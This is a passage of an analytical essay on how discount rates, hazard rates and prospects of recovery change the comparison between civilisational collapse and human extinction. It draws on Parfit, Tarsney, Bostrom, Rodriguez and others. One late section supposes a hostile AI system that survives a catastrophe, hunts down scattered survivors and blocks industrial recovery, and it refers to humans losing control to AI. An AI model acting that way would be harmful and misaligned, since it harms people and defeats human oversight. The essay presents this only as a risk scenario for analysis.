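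Both now have less reason to invest in anything whose benefits come late, which could include work to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this self-defeating, because people who grow more afraid of extinction become less willing to pay to avoid it, which raises the risk further. They think this may help explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics and dangerous AI. They derive it from a model of rational choice and don't test whether warnings about extinction make people more impatient.

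They allow one exception. People who believe a measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of h at the same time. This exception is very large, since hardly anyone would pay for a safety measure they expected to fail. In Thorstad's model, removing the next century's risk is worth one century at any level of h, so greater fear of extinction makes it neither more nor less attractive.

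The paradox is stronger when a measure takes a long time to work and addresses only one of many dangers. Suppose research that starts today would prevent a particular disaster in fifty years. The chance that humanity survives the other dangers until then is 95 per cent if h is 0.1 per cent, 61 per cent if h is 1 per cent, and 8 per cent if h is 5 per cent. Someone who expects many disasters therefore has little reason to spend decades preventing one of them.

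### Effects that wash out

Our actions may make no lasting difference even if people survive for a very long time. A good law may be repealed, or another government might have passed it ten years later anyway. This is a reason to give distant effects less weight in a decision even if extinction is impossible.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney works out how much the limits of prediction matter for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research to prevent extinction would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

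Tarsney estimates that spending a million dollars could raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for those thousand years, the chance would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour. The estimate is deliberately low, because the first dollars probably achieve much more than the average dollar.

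After those thousand years, another event may cancel the difference that the research made. The civilisation it saved could die of another cause. Or, if humanity had gone extinct, another civilisation could have replaced it, either from elsewhere in the universe or from another intelligent species that evolved on Earth. In both cases, what exists from then on no longer depends on whether anyone paid for the research. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate k, the chance that the difference remains after t years is e^(−kt), which has the same form as a discount factor.

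If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life every year, the research adds an expected 0.00012 healthy years for each year that its effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. That requires k to be below 0.0000012 per cent a year, which Tarsney finds very demanding. If our descendants settle other stars, the amount at stake grows over time, and the research does more good than the health programmes as long as k is below about 0.0135 per cent a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years.

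The threshold for an Earth-bound civilisation also depends heavily on the other assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much wellbeing as today, the research would be the better option at any k below 0.6 per cent.

When k is uncertain, its low possible values dominate in the long run, as with h. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that k is no higher than one in a million a year. That alone makes the research worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. But almost the whole case then depends on things that will probably never happen. Tarsney worries that this is fanatical, and suggests that we should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

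The rate k cannot replace a discount rate for wellbeing, because it differs from one action to the next. Two policies could affect the same people in the year 5000, but one effect might be far more likely to last that long. Most damage from a technological disruption would fade as people rebuilt. The effect of extinction would last until another civilisation appeared, or until humanity would have died out anyway. Preventing extinction would therefore have one of the more durable effects of any action, though it is uncertain whether that effect would last for a million years.

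### What ignorance changes

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues more broadly that effects over billions of years should not guide AI policy at all. Housing experts cannot agree on what a policy will do in twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data, and nobody would start a devastating war because they had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Barnett sees no reason to treat AI differently and would judge it mainly by its effects on people alive today, such as faster medical progress. In a separate argument about who would inherit the future, Barnett says that AI systems could carry on a civilisation after us.

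On this view, extinction is still worth preventing. Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI that lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine could have saved might die in that time. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point reduction in risk saves 800 million lives in expectation and a one-point reduction saves 80 million, so neither judgement requires any assumption about the far future.

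Barnett's examples show that our forecasts are poor, not that distant people matter less. Suppose we have no idea whether a policy will help or harm people a million years from now. If we treat gains and losses as equally likely, the expected effect is zero, even though those people count in full. Now suppose new evidence shows that the policy has a one in a thousand chance of greatly helping them and no chance of harming them. The benefit then counts at a thousandth of its full value. With pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, it would still count for practically nothing, however good the evidence became. Ignorance makes us less confident about how we affect the future, and research can sometimes reduce that ignorance.

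Some predictions are also much easier than others. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, imagines trying to guess, five million years ago, what the arrival of humans would mean for chimpanzees. The details would be impossible to predict, but one might guess that humans would come to dominate and chimpanzees would decline in number. Similarly, we cannot foresee the politics of the year 12,000, but we can be fairly sure that if every human dies this century, there will be no humans then. It is much harder to know whether the lives that extinction prevented would have been good.

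Barnett asks for more than this. Anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future would have to show that the delay changes that future permanently. If humans will eventually lose control to AI systems, preventing a takeover now only postpones it, and the extra time is tiny on an astronomical scale. Another reader, Denkenberger, replies that this argument holds only if eventual loss of control is practically certain. Even if it were 99.9999999 per cent likely, the remaining one-in-a-billion chance could outweigh everything else if a future under human control were much better. The arithmetic is right, but, as with Tarsney's calculation, the decision then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate.

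The benefits Barnett expects from AI are also hard to predict. Guthmann objects that Barnett treats the harms as unknowable but the benefits as nearly guaranteed, and points out that even a drug AI invented instantly would need about seven years to win approval. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggests that how far ahead we can predict depends on how much the world changes rather than on how many years pass. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, we might be able to predict only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. We then couldn't reliably forecast how many lives AI would save over a ten-year delay either.

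## How does the discount rate change the gap between a setback and extinction?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believes the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone is very much greater.

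Parfit's reason is the amount of time that remains. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history lasted one day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. At today's population, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants could still have nearly all of the remaining time. Thorstad retells the example in *High risk, low reward* and supposes that recovery would take centuries. On Parfit's scale, five centuries would last less than a twentieth of a second.

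Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction prevents future happiness. Others, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness but care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would agree because the highest achievements probably lie far ahead. Both arguments depend on giving weight to the distant future, and a discount rate of 1 per cent gives it very little.

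### The last 1 per cent

Torres sorts views about human extinction into three families. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, and the empty world afterwards adds nothing. Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but if every death counts the same, it is 99 times smaller. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, adds that dying out might bring suffering of its own, because people could no longer reassure each other that the world isn't ending.

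On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, extinction is bad because of the deaths and also because no people exist afterwards. A disaster gets steadily worse as more people die, and its badness jumps when the last person dies. The size of the jump depends on what the future would have contained.

Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without people, for instance because human lives contain so much suffering. Most still condemn killing. They see the last 80 million deaths as terrible but also as preventing all later suffering, so they could judge total war to be better or worse than the 99 per cent war.

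The discount rate hardly affects how an equivalence view ranks the two wars, since all the deaths come at the start. A higher rate shrinks both the loss Parfit saw in an empty future and the benefit pro-extinctionists see in it. At a high enough rate, the verdicts of all three views depend mainly on what happens to people alive now.

In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield similarly divides theories of population into optimistic, indifferent and pessimistic views of additional lives. He also points out that the alternative to dying out soon is dying out later, so some generation has to be the last and see its projects cut short. He quotes the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference when this happens.

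Discounting gives even an equivalence theorist a reason to postpone extinction. At 1 per cent a year, a delay of 500 years cuts the weight of the same violent end to less than a hundredth. Handfield gives another reason, which does not depend on discounting. Postponement helps the people who would otherwise have been last, and it harms nobody in their place, because the later people who are last instead would not otherwise have existed.

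### A formula for setbacks

Suppose that humanity produces the same amount of wellbeing every year for ever, and that the weight of a year falls at the utility discount rate, δ. A disaster then stops all of it for T years, after which everything returns to normal. The future after the disaster is the same endless stream as before, but it starts T years later, so it keeps a share e^(−δT) of its original value. The share lost is

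1 − e^(−δT)

Extinction loses all of the future's discounted value, while a setback loses only the part before recovery. If the discount rate is δ and recovery comes after T years, the gap between them is a fraction e^(−δT) of the total, which equals the weight given to a year at the time of recovery.

Without discounting, an endless future has infinite total value, so the calculation needs an end date. If humanity has H years left and a setback of T years does not move the end date, the setback loses T/H of the future.

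The table shows a setback of 100 years, with losses measured in years of present wellbeing. The bottom row uses Parfit's billion years as the horizon.

| Discount rate (δ) | Lost in the setback | Lost in extinction | Setback as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 years | 33 years | 95% |
| 1% | 63 years | 100 years | 63% |
| 0.1% | 95 years | 1,000 years | 10% |
| 0 | 100 years | 1,000,000,000 years | 0.00001% |

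At a discount rate of 3 per cent, losing civilisation for a century looks almost as bad as human extinction, but without discounting it looks only a ten-millionth as bad. Lowering the rate from 3 per cent to zero triples the estimated loss from the setback and multiplies the estimated loss from extinction by thirty million. A high discount rate therefore narrows the gap almost entirely by making extinction look less bad.

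The longer a setback lasts, the lower the discount rate needed to make it nearly as bad as extinction. Without discounting, a thousand-year reset loses only a millionth of the future's value. At a rate of 0.1 per cent it loses 63 per cent, and at 1 per cent it loses practically all of it.

If we treat Parfit's 99 per cent war as a setback, we can also use the formula to test his ranking. The step from setback to extinction is larger than the step from peace to setback only if people recover before the weight of a year has fallen by half, which takes 23 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent, 69 years at 1 per cent and 693 years at 0.1 per cent. If recovery takes a century, Parfit's ranking holds at 0.1 per cent and fails at 1 per cent. Someone who agrees with him that future lives have value could therefore still reject his conclusion by discounting at 1 per cent, a rate that many governments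 would consider low.

Time preference is probably not why most people disagree with Parfit, though. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations. It seems more likely that people compare the numbers of deaths.

### How much delay is a point of risk worth?

Bostrom made a similar comparison in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that if our descendants could fill the nearby galaxies with happy people, every year of delay means an enormous number of those people never live. He still concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about the speed of technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. By his estimate, reducing the risk of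 existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so if humanity would otherwise be almost sure to survive, losing 10 million years is about as bad as a one-percentage-point risk of losing the whole billion. More generally, Ord compares the percentage of humanity's lifespan that a delay uses up with the percentage by which a safety measure raises the chance of survival. Over a million-year lifespan, a year's delay is roughly as bad as a one-in-a-million relative drop in that chance. If the chance of survival is only 80 per cent, raising it to 81 per cent is a relative increase of 1.25 per cent, which is worth 12.5 million years out of a billion.

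With discounting, the acceptable delay is the time it takes for the weight of a year to fall by 1 per cent:

| Discount rate (δ) | Delay worth one percentage point of survival |
|---|---|
| 0, with a billion years ahead | 10 million years |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 1% | 1 year |
| 3% | 4 months |

Counting only people who already exist can narrow the gap between a reset and extinction as much as a high discount rate does. Bostrom counts this way in his 2026 paper on superintelligence. He explains in a note to readers that he had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective too, but left this for future work. If existing people have an average of 40 years left, the horizon is 40 years rather than a billion, and one percentage point of survival is worth about five months of delay, even without discounting. A setback of a century would take up all the time they had left.

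### What the formula leaves out

The setback formula gives no value to the lives of survivors and their descendants before recovery. Suppose 1 per cent of humanity survives a reset, lives as well as people do now, and grows in number by 1 per cent a year. The population takes about 460 years to return to its old size. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives a loss of 99 per cent. Counting the lives lived during those years lowers the loss to 94 per cent. If those people's lives were so bad that they would rather not have lived, the loss would be greater than the formula gives.

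A much bigger assumption is that people certainly recover. If they recover with probability c, the expected share of the future's value that remains is c × e^(−δT). Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that survivors never rebuild anything and their lives add nothing of value. Without discounting, this chance reduces the future's expected value by 1 per cent, which is 100,000 times the loss from the century of delay. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it raises the total loss only from 95.0 to 95.1 per cent. The higher a planner's discount rate, therefore, the more they should worry about how long recovery takes rather than whether it happens.

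Some models leave out recovery by treating the end of civilisation as the end of all value. In an appendix, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares continuing science with pausing it for a year, and gives all utility after a "civilization-killing event" a present value of zero. The appendix adds that the value needn't be zero, only very small compared with the alternatives. Whether that is reasonable depends on the discount rate. By our formula, if people took 500 years to rebuild, the remaining value would be 0.7 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent and 61 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

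The result also depends on assuming a constant flow of wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner note that if the population grows at a rate n and every person counts, the discount rate on total wellbeing falls from ρ to ρ − n. A discount rate of 1 per cent with population growth of 0.5 per cent therefore gives an effective rate of 0.5 per cent. The loss from a lost century then depends on how the population recovers. If it catches up with the size it would have reached anyway, 39 per cent of the future's discounted value is lost. If it only resumes growing from where it stopped, everything after that comes a century late and the loss is 63 per cent.

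### A delay that may cost nothing

T/H assumes that humanity will end on a fixed date, so any time lost in a reset is gone for good. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows how much this assumption matters, using a case in which all progress arrives a year early. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which may be much higher. But if something people do or invent causes the end, the end may also come a year early, and humanity would then reach the better years sooner but have one fewer year in total.

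If the end date of history is fixed, a century's setback removes the last century, which might have been the best. Ord shows that the absolute loss from such a delay depends on how good life is at the end, not on how long the future lasts. The same delay therefore removes a smaller share of a longer future.

If the end date moves with progress, the reset delays humanity's future by a century but removes none of it. Without discounting, the only losses are the deaths and hardship of the disaster. The total could even rise, because the survivors' lives add to the original future. With discounting, the loss is again 1 − e^(−δT), because each year of that future comes later and so counts for less.

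The same problem arises with the hazard rate, h. Suppose ρ is zero and δ consists entirely of a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from advanced weapons, so humanity can expect another 1,000 years. A reset destroys the weapons and the knowledge needed to make them, and rebuilding takes 1,000 years. If the survivors face no other dangers in that time, their descendants can still expect 1,000 years after they rebuild. The formula gives a loss of 63 per cent, even though the expected length of technological civilisation has not changed.

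The formula would be right if the survivors faced the same 0.1 per cent risk every year, perhaps because a small population is easy to wipe out. A planner therefore needs to know where the hazard comes from before applying the hazard rate to a reset. Pure time preference, ρ, can be applied without knowing this, because it reduces the value of later wellbeing whatever the dangers are.

### If another species takes over

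When humans die out and other life survives, nobody is left to rebuild. Whatever value the future still has depends on whether another technological species evolves. Let p be the probability that one does, T the number of years before it appears, and v the value of its future compared with the future that humans lost. The expected share of the original value that remains is

p × v × e^(−ρT)

All three inputs are uncertain, and biologists and philosophers disagree about them. With any ordinary rate of pure time preference, though, they hardly matter. The table gives the last factor, e^(−ρT), for three waiting times:

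| Pure time preference (ρ) | 1 million years | 10 million years | 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 10⁻⁴³⁴²⁹ |
| 0.001% | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 0.00001% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year and a wait of 10 million years, raising p from one in a million to certainty would only change the exponent from −4349 to −4343. Making the successors a billion times as happy or as numerous as humans would make no practical difference either. A planner using this rate should be indifferent between a world where crows eventually build cities and one where only microbes survive. To keep half the value of a civilisation that appears after 10 million years, ρ would have to be about 0.000007 per cent, far below any positive rate that economists normally use.

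Without pure time preference, the restart keeps a share p × v of the future's value. If, for illustration, there is an even chance of successors (p = 0.5) and their future would be as valuable as ours (v = 1), half the value is lost. That is far worse than a century's reset, which loses a ten-millionth, but only half as bad as the end of all complex life. The wait for successors loses little value as long as the planet stays habitable. A wait of ten million years would use up 1 per cent of Parfit's billion years, but a wait of 500 million years would use up half of them and so lower v.

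People often discount later benefits because they dislike waiting, but that motive is missing here, since after human extinction nobody would have to wait through the 10 million years. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković discuss beings that can avoid the wait in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which considers whether advanced aliens might sleep until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. A being that can pause its mind until something good becomes available has less reason to discount it, provided the pause is safe and has no other drawbacks.

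Partiality towards our own group is a different motive that could still justify some discounting. Under the schedule based on Mogensen's argument, in which weights stop falling at 1/500, a century's setback would remove about 0.003 per cent of the value of a billion-year future, and a restart after 10 million years would keep 99 per cent of p × v. The restart figure assumes that a later species would get the same weight as human strangers, which Mogensen's argument does not establish.

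### Why the human hazard rate does not carry over

The restart formula uses ρ alone, whereas the setback formula uses δ, which also includes the hazard rate. In a reset, the human survivors could still die out before their descendants recover, so the risk of human extinction reduces the value of what comes later. In a restart, another species has its chance because humans have already died out, so it would make no sense to reduce the value of the successors' lives by the probability of human extinction.

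A planner with no pure time preference who uses the Stern Review's hazard rate of 0.1 per cent would get a discount factor of 10⁻⁴³⁴³ by applying that rate to a restart after 10 million years, when the correct factor is 1.

Anything that could stop a later species from evolving, such as an event that makes the planet uninhabitable, lowers p. If such an event had a constant chance of one in a billion each year, the chance of avoiding it for 10 million years would be 99 per cent. Anything that might destroy the species after it develops technology shortens its civilisation and so lowers v.

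The successors might be safer than we are. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that a mature civilisation that spreads through space would probably have minimised its risks and would have little reason to discount strongly. If humanity faces a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, it can expect another 1,000 years, while a later species facing 0.01 per cent can expect 10,000. If each year is equally valuable, the later species' future is worth ten times ours (v = 10). Even with a one-in-ten chance that the species evolves, the expected value after human extinction, without discounting, equals what humanity would have produced by surviving. But if the successors reinvent the same weapons and face the same hazard as we do, v is 1, and the expected value after extinction is only a tenth of what humanity would have produced.

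## Would people rebuild after a collapse?

If we don't discount the future, even a small chance that people never rebuild after a civilisational reset matters far more than a delay of centuries in rebuilding. Ord therefore worries about an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his very rough estimate that humanity faces a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe of some kind in the next hundred years.

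A full recovery requires survivors to stay alive, their descendants to regain industry, and the new society to be about as good and safe as the old one. There is reasonable evidence about survival, less about industry, and hardly any about what the new society would be like.

### Staying alive

The 80 million survivors of Parfit's imagined war, which kills 99 per cent of people, would outnumber the people of the Roman Empire. The video channel A Happier World, summarising the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), compares their number with the world's population in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have modern tools, libraries and some trained engineers.

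The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each is to lead to extinction within about a generation, supposing that civilisation collapses:

| Deaths | Initial survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, a worse nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

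She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several genetic diseases.

Many more people would die after the catastrophe. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects food and other supplies to last billions of survivors a year at most, and people to fight over them until perhaps 10 to 100 million are left. The remaining supplies might then last up to a decade, giving people time to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people now live by subsistence farming, and many of them would know what to do. In a war between the United States and Russia, nuclear winter might cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern by only 5 to 10°C, so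 people could probably still grow food in Australia and New Zealand.

Equipment and fitness don't guarantee survival. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died slowly in the Arctic, where the Inuit were thriving, because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such lost expeditions had lacked, and found almost all of it. That is mildly reassuring, but reading about seal hunting doesn't give people the skill to do it.

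Rodriguez's best argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in eight groups of a million, the chance is 92 per cent, but it is hard to see why a group that large would be so likely to die out. The calculation fails if one cause can kill many groups at once, such as a disease that spreads between them. Rodriguez also leaves out a second catastrophe and the possibility that people stagnate for centuries and then die out.

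### Regaining industry

Past societies have often recovered from disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population took about two centuries to recover. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. Rome's population did not return to its ancient peak until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the city's decline. But Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and no known collapse has killed more than 20 per cent of the world's people, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if industry stopped everywhere.

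Farming would probably return even if survivors lost it. People in several regions developed it independently after the last ice age, once the climate stabilised, and survivors could start with domesticated crops and seed vaults. The industrial revolution, however, happened only once. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Historians disagree about whether China was close to industrialising or lacked something essential.

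In a rough draft on whether technology would return, Rodriguez allows that Britain may have been lucky to industrialise when it did. If only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialised as early as ours did, the expected wait from the start of farming to industrialisation is about 90,000 years. But survivors would have books and old engines to learn from, so she estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

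In *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), the collapse researcher Florian Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop a complex state and 500 to industrialise. These are typical times for societies that completed each stage, so they indicate how long recovery might take if it happens, but not how likely it is. Jehn expects survivors to return to pre-industrial levels but is unsure whether they would get further.

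Rodriguez's odds of recovery, between 97 and 99.99 per cent, look more precise than they are. She takes the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes as 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, and calculates the chance that people avoid extinction until they have rebuilt. Even if rebuilding were expected to take 90,000 years, the same method would give about 91 per cent. But the method assumes that people who survive long enough will always rebuild, which is the main point in dispute. Rodriguez has since said that she finds permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

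### Less coal and a worse climate

Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the world's easily accessible coal. MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95 per cent or more with today's resources, but below 90 per cent if we use up the accessible fossil fuels, according to a passage quoted in *fruit picking as an existential risk*, an online essay about repeated collapses. On these figures, using up those fuels at least doubles the chance that people never recover.

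Survivors might manage without fossil fuels. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation, argues in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (reposted by Isegoria) that modern industry has few good ways to reach very high temperatures without burning something, but that the fuel needn't be fossil. Charcoal is the obvious candidate, though it takes a lot of woodland. *irrecoverable collapse*, an online essay that is gloomier about recovery, leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal.

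A reader of *Should we buy coal mines?*, which considers buying mines to save coal for later civilisations, roughly estimates a 5 per cent chance that industry never returns after a collapse. The reader guesses that doubling the remaining fossil fuels would remove only a twentieth of that risk, lowering it to 4.75 per cent. MacAskill seems to think fuel matters more, but both sets of figures are personal judgements that nobody can test.

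Metals are less of a problem if people rebuild in a century or two than if they need five thousand years, because far more of our scrap would still be usable. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that later societies might find it as easy to develop as we did, because we have left so much refined material. But according to *fruit picking as an existential risk*, much of it could corrode within about 500 years. Recycling also uses up metal. If people lose 5 per cent each time they recycle it, half is gone after about 13 rounds.

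Climate change could be a bigger obstacle. MacAskill doubts that it could directly cause a collapse. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that richer countries could adapt and that temperate regions would suffer fairly little harm. But people who had already lost their industry would no longer be rich, so they couldn't count on adapting in the same way. Ord points out that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas would never become too hot and humid for people to survive. But building an industrial economy there would be much harder than surviving.

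Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, reports in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) that 1.5 to 2°C of warming would probably push six of sixteen major parts of the climate system past a point where change sustains itself. These include the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, whose slow collapse would keep raising sea levels long after industry had shut down. A society trying to rebuild would therefore face a less stable climate than the one in which farming began.

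*Irrecoverable collapse* adds that the population might never grow back. The essay draws on work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, and on the argument by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that technological progress depends on population size. A small population could last for a very long time without regaining industry, and far fewer people would then live in total. Low birth rates are mostly a worry for rich societies, though, and Europe's mostly farming population did recover after the Black Death.

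### A worse society, or a more dangerous one

In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both possible but unlikely. He is more concerned with which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, where slavery or dictatorship might be far more common than they are today. If people were certain to rebuild but their future was 10 per cent less valuable than ours would have been, the loss over a billion years, without discounting, would be a million times as large as that from a century's delay.

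In the same book, Kemp links societies' fragility to inequality and to hierarchies that extract wealth from those below. If he is right, survivors who rebuilt those hierarchies would make their societies fragile again. People might instead remember what destroyed their ancestors' cities and be more careful with weapons.

*fruit picking as an existential risk* focuses on safety. In its version of the "time of perils", the danger ends only when people have spread so widely through space that no single disaster can reach everyone. If the yearly risk of collapse is r and this period lasts N years, the chance of getting through it is (1 − r)^N. The essay's most optimistic estimate of N is 120 years, counted from the first nuclear weapons in 1945, which leaves about 40 to go. After a collapse, people would have to start the 120 years again, and scarce resources might make progress slower:

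| Yearly risk | Now, with 40 years left | After a collapse, same pace | 1.4 times slower | 4 times slower | 16 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |

If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and development is 16 times slower after a collapse, one collapse removes 84 per cent of the chance of success, so the essay counts it as 0.84 of an extinction. This assumes the society faces the same yearly danger for 1,920 years, but a civilisation too short of energy to develop quickly might also build fewer weapons. The essay concedes that nobody can estimate the slowdown even to within a factor of ten.

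### When civilisation gets several attempts

A society that collapses a second time might still rebuild again. Suppose each attempt at civilisation reaches lasting safety with probability s, or collapses and later recovers with probability c. (In the earlier setback formula, c was the chance of recovery alone.) Otherwise it ends in extinction or permanent stagnation. The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is s, on the second cs, on the third c²s, and so on. Adding these up gives the chance of eventual success:

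s + cs + c²s + … = s/(1 − c)

If s is 60 per cent and c is 30 per cent, humanity's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.6/0.7, or 86 per cent. Without second chances, it would be 60 per cent.

If every attempt has the same odds, people who have fully rebuilt have the same 86 per cent chance of success as before the collapse. If, just after the collapse, their chance of rebuilding is 90 per cent, their chance of eventual success is 0.9 × 86 per cent, or about 77 per cent. The collapse has then done a tenth as much damage to humanity's prospects as extinction would have.

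Later attempts may be harder or easier than ours. The table keeps our own odds at s = 60 per cent and c = 30 per cent, gives every later attempt different odds, and assumes a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding after the present civilisation collapses:

| Odds of each later attempt | Eventual success, before any collapse | Just after one collapse | Loss compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer (s = 80%, c = 15%) | 88% | 85% | 4% |
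| The same (s = 60%, c = 30%) | 86% | 77% | 10% |
| Harder (s = 40%, c = 40%) | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Much harder (s = 10%, c = 50%) | 66% | 18% | 73% |

The chance of rebuilding is the same in every row, but the loss from a collapse ranges from 4 to 73 per cent of the loss from extinction. A planner who considers only whether industry returns could therefore badly underestimate the damage. In the top row, people who had finished rebuilding would have a 94 per cent chance of success, which is higher than before the collapse. This does not make a collapse desirable, because the model leaves out the billions of deaths and we have little evidence that survivors would be wiser.

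Time is unlikely to limit the number of attempts to rebuild. If each took 5,000 years, a billion years would be enough for 200,000 of them. Shortages of fuel and metals and a damaged climate would limit attempts much sooner, and could also move later ones from the second row of the table towards the last.

### If the AI system survives

People could use AI to fight a nuclear war or design a pathogen, and an AI system might trigger a nuclear launch or shut down communications by itself. If power stations and chip factories then stopped, the AI systems would soon stop too. Survivors would face hunger, cold and disease, but these dangers would ease. Rodriguez expects the worst climate effects of a nuclear war to last a decade at most. A pathogen would leave buildings, tools and books intact.

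A hostile AI system that kept running could search for survivors and respond to whatever they did, so the fates of the 800 isolated groups in Rodriguez's calculation would no longer be independent. If there were a 20 per cent chance that it would find and kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 20 per cent instead of 1 in 3,000, and dividing the same people into more groups would hardly help.

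The AI system could also prevent recovery without killing anyone else. If it destroyed every new power station or kept the mines for itself, people might farm for thousands of years and never regain industry. Suppose this cut the chance of rebuilding from 90 to 5 per cent. If later attempts were as promising as ours, the chance of eventual success would be about 4 per cent, and the collapse would damage humanity's prospects 95 per cent as much as extinction would.

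Survivors in remote places might outlast AI systems that still depended on human workers, but they could not count on doing so if robots could already run the mines, power stations and chip factories. The same attack could therefore cause a temporary reset at one stage of automation and a permanent loss of control at a later one.

Even if the AI system stopped, descendants who regained today's technology could eventually build another. Their chances would depend on why the first attempt had failed. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard to control. If it is easy, s is 90 per cent and c is 5 per cent. If it is hard, s is 10 per cent and c is 60 per cent. The chance of eventual success is then about 60 per cent. After a collapse caused by AI, the hard case becomes much more likely, and the chance falls to about 30 per cent even if people are certain to rebuild.

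The collapse would have shown that AI was probably hard to control all along, without making it any harder. That knowledge would help only if it reached the people who next built such systems, perhaps thousands of years later. *irrecoverable collapse* notes that engineers have found ways to store data in quartz glass and dried DNA for very long periods, but hardly anyone has studied how to make an archive that a society without modern technology could understand.

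## Would another technological species evolve if humans died out?

At any ordinary rate of pure time preference, the evolution of another technological species is worth practically nothing because it would take so long. A planner who gives later wellbeing its full weight, however, needs to know how likely such a species is to evolve and how long that would take.

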